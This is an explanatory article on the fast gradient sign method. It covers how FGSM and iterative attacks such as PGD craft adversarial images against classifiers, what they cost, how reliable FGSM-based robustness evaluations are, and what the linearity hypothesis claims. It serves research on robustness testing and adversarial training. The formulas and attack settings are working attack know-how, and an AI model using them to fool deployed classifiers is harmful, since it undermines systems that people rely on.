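# Advantages and disadvantages of the fast gradient sign method

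## How the fast gradient sign method works and what it costs

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. It moves each number in the input up or down by the same small amount, whichever direction increases the model's error. Finding those directions takes a single gradient computation, roughly the work of one training step on the same input.

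Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Szegedy and others had already shown that neural networks have adversarial examples, but their search ran a computationally intensive optimisation routine for every image, so producing such examples in bulk was impractical until FGSM. Researchers have since used FGSM to attack models, to measure how well models withstand attack, and to make training data for models that should withstand it better. Stronger attacks followed within two years, but FGSM remains in use. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the primary gradient-based test of robustness.

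### Classifiers, losses and perturbation budgets

Most work on FGSM concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers (for a colour image, three per pixel) and returns a probability for each class. The loss measures how bad that output is, given the true class. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

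Training lowers a model's average loss by adjusting its weights. It uses an algorithm called backpropagation to compute how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker can run the same algorithm with the weights held fixed to compute how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. The result is the input gradient, which has one number per input value. TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* does this in a few lines of code. It passes a photograph of a Labrador through a trained network, computes the loss for the correct label, and differentiates that loss with respect to the photograph.

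Basic FGSM is a white-box attack, meaning it requires full access to the target model, because it uses that model's weights to compute the perturbation. Someone without that access can attempt a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a different model and trying the result on the target.

The attack also needs a limit on the size of the change, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. The standard limit for FGSM uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single input value. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any one value may change. With ε = 8 on the usual 0-to-255 image scale, a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and every value in the image may change at once. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain that a small enough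 change should leave the true class of the image as it was, so the classifier's answer should not change either. They also concede that this model of an attacker is highly limited and matches real threats imperfectly.

A value of ε means little without the scale of the pixel values it applies to. Many researchers divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which turns an ε of 8 into 8/255, or about 0.031. The TensorFlow tutorial rescales images to run from −1 to 1, so its ε of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale and to nearly 13 on the 0-to-255 scale.

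Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified ε. An undefended model is one trained in the ordinary way, on clean data only.

### From a linear approximation to the sign of the gradient

Ideally, the attacker would find the perturbation δ that raises the loss L(x + δ, y) the most, where x is the input, y is its true label, and no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls this the inner maximisation problem and treats FGSM and related methods as attempts to solve it. For a neural network the problem is nonconvex, which here means that the loss can have many separate peaks among the allowed perturbations, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still describes an exact solution as very difficult to find.

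FGSM solves an easier problem instead. Write g for the input gradient at x. Close to x, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each input value now has a term of its own, and no term depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is the largest permitted increase, δᵢ = +ε. Where gᵢ is negative, it is the largest permitted decrease, δᵢ = −ε. The size of gᵢ has no bearing on the choice. Putting the entries back together gives the method:

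x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and sign replaces each positive entry with +1, each negative entry with −1 and each zero entry with 0. In practice, a final step clips each pixel of x′ to the valid range from black to white.

Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short. No other perturbation within the budget gives a larger predicted rise. Chan (2020), in lecture slides from Purdue University, uses Hölder's inequality to prove the equivalent statement for a two-class linear classifier. The inequality caps the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ at the largest absolute entry of δ times the sum of the absolute entries of g, and the sign vector reaches that cap. For neural networks, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) write in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly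 but may still produce a sub-optimal adversarial example.

For an input with three values on the 0-to-1 scale, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also 0.1, adds (0.1, −0.04, 0.002). Its predicted rise is only 0.058 because it leaves most of the permitted change to the second and third values unused.

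This advantage comes only from the ℓ∞ limit. If the limit were on the perturbation's Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the raw gradient would be the best direction. A step along it with the same length as the FGSM step, about 0.173, has a predicted rise of 0.093.

The third value contributes little in the example, though FGSM changes it as much as the first, but such small contributions add up in a real image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute gradient entry were 0.001 and ε were 8/255, the predicted rise in the loss would be about 4.7, enough to take the probability of the true class from 0.9 to below 0.01. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its changes agree with the gradient about as often as they oppose it. If the gradient entries were all equal in size, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each value would typically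 shift the predicted loss by about 0.012.

Larger images should be easier to attack, other things being equal. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, before training, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Four times as many pixels would then double the predicted rise in loss for the same ε, rather than quadruple it, because the individual entries shrink as their number grows.

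For some models, FGSM chooses the perturbation without approximation. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, it finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, a two-class classifier that computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a probability. FGSM shifts that sum towards the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest shift the budget allows. Deep networks are not linear, so the method relies on them being close enough to linear over a distance of ε, as Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized.

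FGSM as described pushes the model away from the right answer and leaves open which wrong answer it gives. A targeted version picks the wrong answer beforehand. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write it as

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

where t is the chosen wrong class. The sign in front of ε has flipped because the attacker now wants to lower a loss, the one the model would have if t were the true label, and lowering it raises the probability of t. The target can be a random class or the one to which the model gives the least probability. The cost is the same single gradient, and the formula makes no use of the true label.

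### Repeating the step

A large step has an obvious weakness. FGSM measures the slope once, at the original input, and commits every value to a full move of ε on that evidence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned the step into a loop, the basic iterative method:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
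3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value to within ε of the original and to the valid pixel range.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

With ε = 8, clipping keeps a pixel value that was originally 250 between 242 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by rough judgement, to let the perturbation reach the limit of ε without making the experiments too slow. With one step and α = ε, the loop is the same as FGSM. With more steps, a pixel value that rose early on can come back down if the sign of its gradient changes.

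Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, differs mainly in where it begins:

1. Pick a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Take k signed gradient steps of size α, clipping after each one as above.
3. If the budget of computing time allows, repeat the whole run from r random points and keep the most damaging result.

"Projected" refers to the clipping, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. "Descent" is used by convention, although the attack increases the loss. For MNIST (handwritten digits), Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they used 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, which gives the perturbation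 room to change direction.

Carlini and colleagues consider the basic iterative method and PGD nearly identical apart from PGD's random start, and see little use in running both on the same model. Other gradient-based attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction instead of the worst-case perturbation within a fixed ε.

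### Counting gradients

The natural unit of cost is one input gradient, which takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to differentiate it. FGSM needs 1. An iterative attack of k steps needs k, and with r restarts it needs k times r. Over a test set of 10,000 images the totals come to:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Gradients for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
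| FGSM | 1 | 10,000 |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 8 (0 to 255) | 10 | 100,000 |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 400,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 20,000,000 |

The last row is the heaviest setting that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST.

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the image. This treats each forward or backward pass as taking about the same compute. On that basis, FGSM takes about as much compute as two classifications, plus a third to check whether the attack worked.

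Measured running time grows almost in proportion to the number of gradients computed. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image models with PGD, using five restarts at each of two step sizes. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 raised the gradients per image from 100 to 2,000 and the total time for all 42 models from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, a factor of 19.

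A step count can understate an attack's computation because it leaves out the passes added by restarts and automatic tuning. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, therefore logs every forward and backward pass and halts any attack that exceeds its limit. A step can also require less than two full passes. Hou and colleagues noticed that a network's internal values hardly change between late steps of an iterative attack, and by reusing them they achieved comparable results in adversarial training with 30% of the original computational budget.

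The extra computation of iterative attacks matters most in adversarial training, where a model is trained on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. The attack has to run again for every batch of images throughout training. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. An update on FGSM examples takes two of each, and one on ten-step PGD examples takes eleven of each, in line with Hou and colleagues' figure of around ten times the computation of normal training. Computing 2,000 gradients to attack a single image is manageable, but when training a large model on millions of images, the difference between one gradient and ten per attack can determine whether adversarial training is feasible.

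### What "reliable" can mean

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that FGSM "reliably causes a wide variety of models to misclassify their input". Three years later, Mądry and colleagues wrote that "FGSM-only evaluations are not fully reliable". Both statements can be true, because "reliable" can mean that the attack fools the model, that it comes near the worst perturbation within the budget, or that its failure shows the model is robust.

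Anyone can easily check whether the attack fools the model by running the altered image through the classifier. The derivation doesn't guarantee success. The formula predicts that the loss will rise, but it may not rise, or may rise too little to change the model's answer. Kurakin and colleagues therefore call the image a "candidate" adversarial image until the model has misclassified it. Results are usually summarized as the success rate at a given ε, which needs to be reported with the model's accuracy on clean images. If a classifier already misclassifies a tenth of the clean images, that tenth can count as successes even if the attack has no effect.

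An attack can do well by that standard and still be far from the worst case. Suppose FGSM fools a model on 90% of images at ε = 8, and another attack fools it on the same images at ε = 2. Testing with FGSM alone would make the model look much more robust than it is. The worst case is usually intractable to compute, so researchers compare an attack with the best one known. Cinà and colleagues build a composite attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in their collection found. They then plot robust accuracy against ε for the composite and for the attack under test. Their score, optimality, is the area between the clean-accuracy line and the tested attack's curve, divided by the same area for the composite. Both areas are measured up to the ε at which the composite brings accuracy to zero. An attack scores 1 if it matches the composite on every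 image and 0 if it never succeeds in that range. Because the scores are relative to known attacks, they would fall if someone found a better one.

PGD often serves as the standard for judging FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues gave a reason for trusting it. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images until the loss stopped rising, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. PGD can be much weaker when it stops earlier, depending on the model. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, which limited perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.25 with pixels from 0 to 1, the widely used network ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 steps of PGD, but only 8.4% after 200. For another network, DINO ViT-S/16, the figure was just 2.0 percentage points lower after 200 steps than after 10. A comparison of FGSM with PGD therefore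 depends on how long the PGD ran.

The riskiest use of FGSM is to infer from a failed attack that a model is robust. Although a successful attack proves that a damaging perturbation exists, a failed one proves only that the perturbation it tried was harmless. For an input with n values, the permitted region is a box with 2ⁿ corners, and FGSM normally tests only one of them. Robust accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on accuracy against all perturbations within ε.

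Accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and it can be very loose under gradient masking, when the model's gradients stop pointing to damaging perturbations although such perturbations exist. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a mild case for a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. The model's accuracy was 14.04% under white-box FGSM and 13.22% under FGSM computed on a separately trained network of the same design. The gap is small, but the white-box attack should have been the stronger one because it had full access to the target. The problem arose on images where the model's loss was practically zero. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks along with the loss, and taking the sign scales whatever is left, meaningful or not, to a full step of ε. Failed attacks on those images reflect a useless gradient,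 and the other network's gradients did raise the loss.

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Kurakin, accept FGSM as one part of an evaluation but not as the only attack. They say it was designed to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to measure robustness.

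## One gradient step against undefended classifiers

Before FGSM, making a single adversarial example meant solving an optimisation problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a wrong label and looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that would make the network output that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss for the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that computes many gradients and estimates curvature from the differences between them. They searched over different weightings, rerunning the optimiser for each.

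This worked on every image and network tested, and the changes were hard to see. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried adversarial training, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training data and continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and 1.6% with a penalty on large weights. But they had to run the optimiser again each time they refreshed the pool. Goodfellow and colleagues considered that impractical, and say the amount of computation is part of why nobody had shown such training to beat dropout on a leading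 benchmark. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per example, which made it practical to generate a fresh set for every batch.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues developed FGSM from their hypothesis that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Some researchers had suspected the opposite cause, the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, while Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit.

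Their argument starts with a model that has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, giving the output w·x. A perturbation η changes this output to

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If each entry of η is +ε or −ε, with the same sign as the matching weight, every term of w·η is positive. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output rises by εmn. Because ε limits the change to each input separately, this shift can grow in proportion to n without any single change getting bigger.

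An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every weight in a linear model has size 0.1 and ε is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights shifts the output by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Random noise that adds +ε or −ε to each pixel with equal chance is the same size, but most of its terms cancel, so the typical shift is only 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7. The aligned perturbation is stronger by a factor of √n, where n is the number of input values. This factor is 28 for MNIST and about 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values.

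Suppose the output is 10 and the model converts it to a probability with the logistic function. The model is then 99.995% sure of its answer. Noise that lowers the output by 0.7 leaves it 99.991% sure, while the aligned perturbation brings the output to −9.6 and the probability to 0.007%. (This ignores clipping, which on real MNIST images would cancel any change that tries to make a black pixel blacker.)

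Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, because an 8-bit image discards any finer detail. A linear model with enough inputs reacts anyway, because it adds up the effects of the small changes across all its inputs.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers have made them more linear because near-linear networks are easier to train. A ReLU, the most common kind of unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Networks made of such units are piecewise linear, so the gradient at the original image remains a good guide to how the loss changes as long as the perturbed image stays on the same piece or on similar ones. Even networks with curved sigmoid units usually operate in the nearly straight part of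 the curve, because designers carefully tune them to stay there.

### Why one step is exact for logistic regression

The gradient of logistic regression shows why FGSM involves no approximation there. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and call y(w·x + b) the margin, where b is a constant that the model learns. The margin is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), and its gradient with respect to the input is

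∇ₓL = −y · σ(−margin) · w

where σ is the logistic function. Its value is always positive, so it affects the length of the gradient and never the sign of an entry. FGSM therefore adds −εy · sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the most the budget allows. Since the loss depends on the input only through the margin, this is the worst case.

Taking more steps would gain nothing. The signs of the gradient are the same at every point, so PGD would end up at the same corner of the permitted region. For the same reason, every image of one class gets the same pattern, and every image of the other class gets its negative.

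Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. Because FGSM is exact here, no other attack with this ε could produce a higher error rate, and the images still classified correctly are robust to every perturbation within the budget. FGSM is not guaranteed to be exact even for a linear classifier with ten classes, because the gradient mixes the weights of several classes in proportions that vary with the input.

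### What the 2014 experiments found

The claim that FGSM "reliably" fools many models rests mainly on these error rates from Goodfellow and colleagues:

| Undefended model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
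| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The values of ε are large. On MNIST, ε is 0.25, or nearly 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this value by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so its ε of 0.1 isn't a tenth of the range from black to white.

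In the best-known example, a far smaller ε of 0.007 made GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, label a panda as a gibbon. This ε is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. However, this is only one picture, and the paper gives no error rate for ImageNet. It also doesn't compare FGSM with a slower search at the same ε, so the results show that the attack fools models but not how close it comes to the worst case.

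Several of the experiments test explanations for adversarial examples. Averaging twelve networks should remove most adversarial examples that come from the quirks of individual networks, but the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of the perturbed images. Even perturbations computed against a single member gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. The generative model, which learns what the data look like as well as how to label them, did no better.

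The RBF (radial basis function) network is strongly nonlinear. Its units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, so it assigns low confidence to unfamiliar inputs. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of images, but the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. That fits the linearity hypothesis, but responding only near learned centres also makes the network generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper RBF networks resulted in high training error.

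Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε to move one digit image along the FGSM direction. The maxout network's class scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and it misclassified the image over long, unbroken ranges of ε rather than in scattered pockets.

The hypothesis could also explain why different models often make the same mistake, since they may all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. When the maxout network and the shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks both misclassified one, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour is a major cause of shared errors but doesn't explain all of them.

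### The first network trained on FGSM examples

With an attack that took little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues returned to adversarial training. Each update minimised the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. At first the benefit was better accuracy on ordinary digits, as the test error of a maxout network with dropout fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and stopped training according to its error on adversarial images, which gave an average test error of 0.782% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had a test error of 1.14%.

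Adversarial training reduced error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise was much less effective, with an error under FGSM of 86.2% when +ε or −ε was added at random to each pixel and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.

But Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network only with FGSM, the attack it had trained against, so its worst-case error could be much higher than 17.9%. A network can learn to resist FGSM's perturbations but not those of other attacks. In label leaking, for example, it infers the true label from the perturbation itself.

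In the paper, the adversarially trained network had an error of 19.6% on FGSM examples computed on the ordinary network, slightly more than the 17.9% on examples computed from its own gradients. This looks suspicious in hindsight because the CIFAR-10 model with mild gradient masking showed the same pattern. An iterative attack would have been the natural check.

### FGSM beside iterative attacks on current models

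FGSM now usually serves as a quick first test, with PGD as the stronger one. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes FGSM as a computationally light baseline, well suited to teaching and to benchmarks such as MNIST. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, notes that FGSM underestimates worst-case vulnerability. Recent measurements on undefended models show the size of this underestimate.

Two of the comparisons use convolutional networks called ResNets. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, and *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) includes the same test for a ResNet-50.

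*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) gives figures for three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers. These models split an image into patches and use attention to relate them to one another. The test images came from 100 ImageNet classes.

In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) ran a small test on a vision-language model, which takes an image together with text. They trained a version of LLaVA-OneVision with a half-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a statement about a picture is true, then attacked it on 40 examples.

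| Model | ε (0-to-1 scale) | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under an iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 94.98% | 18.72% | 0.00% (PGD) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 81.48% | 17.09% | 2.00% (PGD, 10 steps) |
| DeiT-Tiny | 8/255 | 64.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% (basic iterative, 10 steps) |
| DeiT-Small | 8/255 | 80.9% | 40.7% | 6.5% (basic iterative, 10 steps) |
| DeiT-Base | 8/255 | 81.5% | 45.4% | 11.0% (basic iterative, 10 steps) |
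| LLaVA-OneVision | 4/255 | 72.5% | 50.0% | 0% (PGD, 5 starts of 100 steps) |

One step is still enough to show that an undefended model is vulnerable. Accuracy falls by at least 22 percentage points in every row. FGSM is also fast on transformers. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), it cut a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.28% to 22.58% at ε = 8/255 and ran in 0.51 seconds, while ten steps of PGD took 4.04 seconds.

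However, one step is a poor guide to how vulnerable the model is. Under FGSM, DeiT-Base still correctly classified more than half of the images it had got right before the attack. A ten-step attack with momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, cut its accuracy to 1.7%. DeiT-Base also appeared more than twice as robust as DeiT-Tiny under FGSM, but the momentum attack reduced all three DeiT models to below 2%, almost eliminating the apparent advantage of size.

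A variant of FGSM lowers these models' accuracy further than plain FGSM while still using a single gradient. It starts from a random point within the budget, takes one signed step of 10/255 and clips the total perturbation to 8/255. It left DeiT-Tiny with 6.6% accuracy and DeiT-Base with 26.6%. Random noise alone has little effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the FGSM budget, lowered DeiT-Base's accuracy only from 81.5% to 76.5%. The variant's gain must come from measuring the gradient away from the original image, from the longer step, or from both.

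The vision-language model's 50% under FGSM comes from only 40 images, so the real rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The gap to PGD is too wide for this uncertainty to change the comparison. Syfullah and Khalil also ran PGD on a surrogate model whose output layer was the only part they had trained, then used the resulting images against the target. The target's accuracy fell to 25%, so an iterative attack without access to the target did more damage than FGSM with full access.

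In the same experiments, Syfullah and Khalil built versions of the model in which simulated quantum circuits replaced one component. FGSM caused no new errors in two of them, leaving accuracy at 55%, while PGD reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. These two versions were hardly better than guessing even without an attack, but anyone who tested them with FGSM alone would have concluded that they were perfectly robust on the images they classified correctly.

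*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses PGD as its main attack on the vision-language models LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision because PGD finds adversarial examples much more effectively than FGSM.

An iterative attack can do worse than FGSM when badly configured. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) revisits an earlier result in which PGD looked weaker than FGSM on classifiers for cybersecurity data. The PGD runs took ten steps of 0.01, in units of each feature's standard deviation. At the larger budget of ε = 0.30, ten steps cover at most a third of the permitted distance, while FGSM covers all of it in one step. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased and overtook FGSM from 0.05 upwards. FGSM has the modest advantage of having no separate step size to set, which also makes it a useful check on PGD. If PGD does worse than FGSM at the same ε, its settings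 are the first thing to suspect.

### Where the linearity hypothesis stands

The gap between FGSM and PGD is evidence of nonlinearity. If a network were linear over the whole distance ε, the two attacks would do equal damage, as they do for logistic regression. On DeiT-Base at 8/255 their results are far apart, so the gradient at the original image is often a poor guide to the worst perturbation. Nonlinearity may not be the only cause of the gap, since a very confident network can have a gradient too small to be informative. Goodfellow and colleagues' basic claim that linear behaviour is sufficient for adversarial examples still holds, because one linear step produces many of them.

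The dimension argument is also incomplete. The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but so can the clean output, which is a sum over the same inputs. In the MNIST example, if each of the 784 pixels contributed 0.03 in favour of the right class, the output would be 23.5 and would withstand the shift of 19.6. Doubling the number of pixels would double both numbers. High dimension makes a linear model fragile only when the contribution per pixel is small compared with ε times the weight, and the argument doesn't explain why training should produce such models.

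Researchers now generally treat linearity as one of several causes. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside the geometry of decision boundaries, large singular values in weight matrices, and reliance on features that predict the label well but break under small changes. Gorton and Lewis write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism.

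Their own candidate explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small artificial models, robustness changed when they varied the amount of superposition. Adversarial training also altered superposition in those models and in a ResNet-18. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives linearity a secondary role in this kind of explanation: it makes gradient-based attacks possible, while the arrangement of overlapping features determines which directions are sensitive.

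Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also start from high dimension but reason about volume. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class vary along only 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, so a small step is enough to reach a wrong class. Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional sets correlated with higher robust accuracy, but the paper's causal argument covers only a simplified geometric model.

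The older idea is still in use. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies "unlearnable" data, which is altered so that models trained on it learn little of use. It uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network has become, reasoning that a single step is more effective on a straighter loss surface. This measure is rough because a network with larger gradients, or with less confidence in its correct answers, would also lose more accuracy without being any more linear.

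## What happens on ImageNet as the perturbation grows

If a network were linear over any distance, a larger ε would always raise the loss further. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of ε on a pretrained, undefended Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They attacked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale.

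FGSM halved accuracy at the smallest values of ε. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and declined slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so FGSM adds about 41 to 47 percentage points.

At ε = 128, people can't recognise the images either, because FGSM changes every value by the full ε. The network's collapse there is therefore not evidence of a weakness. Every value from 0 to 255 lies within 128 of mid-grey, so an attacker allowed changes this large could turn any photograph into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier could tell the results apart. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in their later experiments, because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they see them at all.

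### One gradient against twenty

Many of the mistakes that FGSM causes on ImageNet are mild, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. To get stranger ones, Kurakin and colleagues aimed for the class that the network considered least likely for the clean image. They tried this target with a single step and with the repeated steps of their basic iterative method, which compute 5 gradients at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues give these accuracies for undefended Inception v3 networks:

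| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a network trained for fewer steps, so differences of a point or two from the other rows mean little.

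At ε = 16, the iterative least-likely-class attack reduces accuracy to 0.7% using 20 gradients, while FGSM reduces it to 36.7% using one. Much of the iterative attack's advantage already appears at ε = 4, where five gradients reduce accuracy to 5.5%, far lower than FGSM achieves with four times the perturbation.

Neither repeating the step nor changing the target is enough by itself. At ε = 16, accuracy is still 25.9% under the basic iterative method, which pushes away from the true class, and 29.5% after a single step towards the least likely class. The target may matter because the gradient for the true class nearly vanishes when a network gives the right answer a probability close to 1, while the gradient for the least likely class remains usable.

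In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues found a wider gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly before the attack. At ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the images, while ten steps of the iterative method fooled it on all of them. On three other undefended networks, FGSM succeeded on 55.3% to 72.9% of the images and the iterative method on at least 98.6%.

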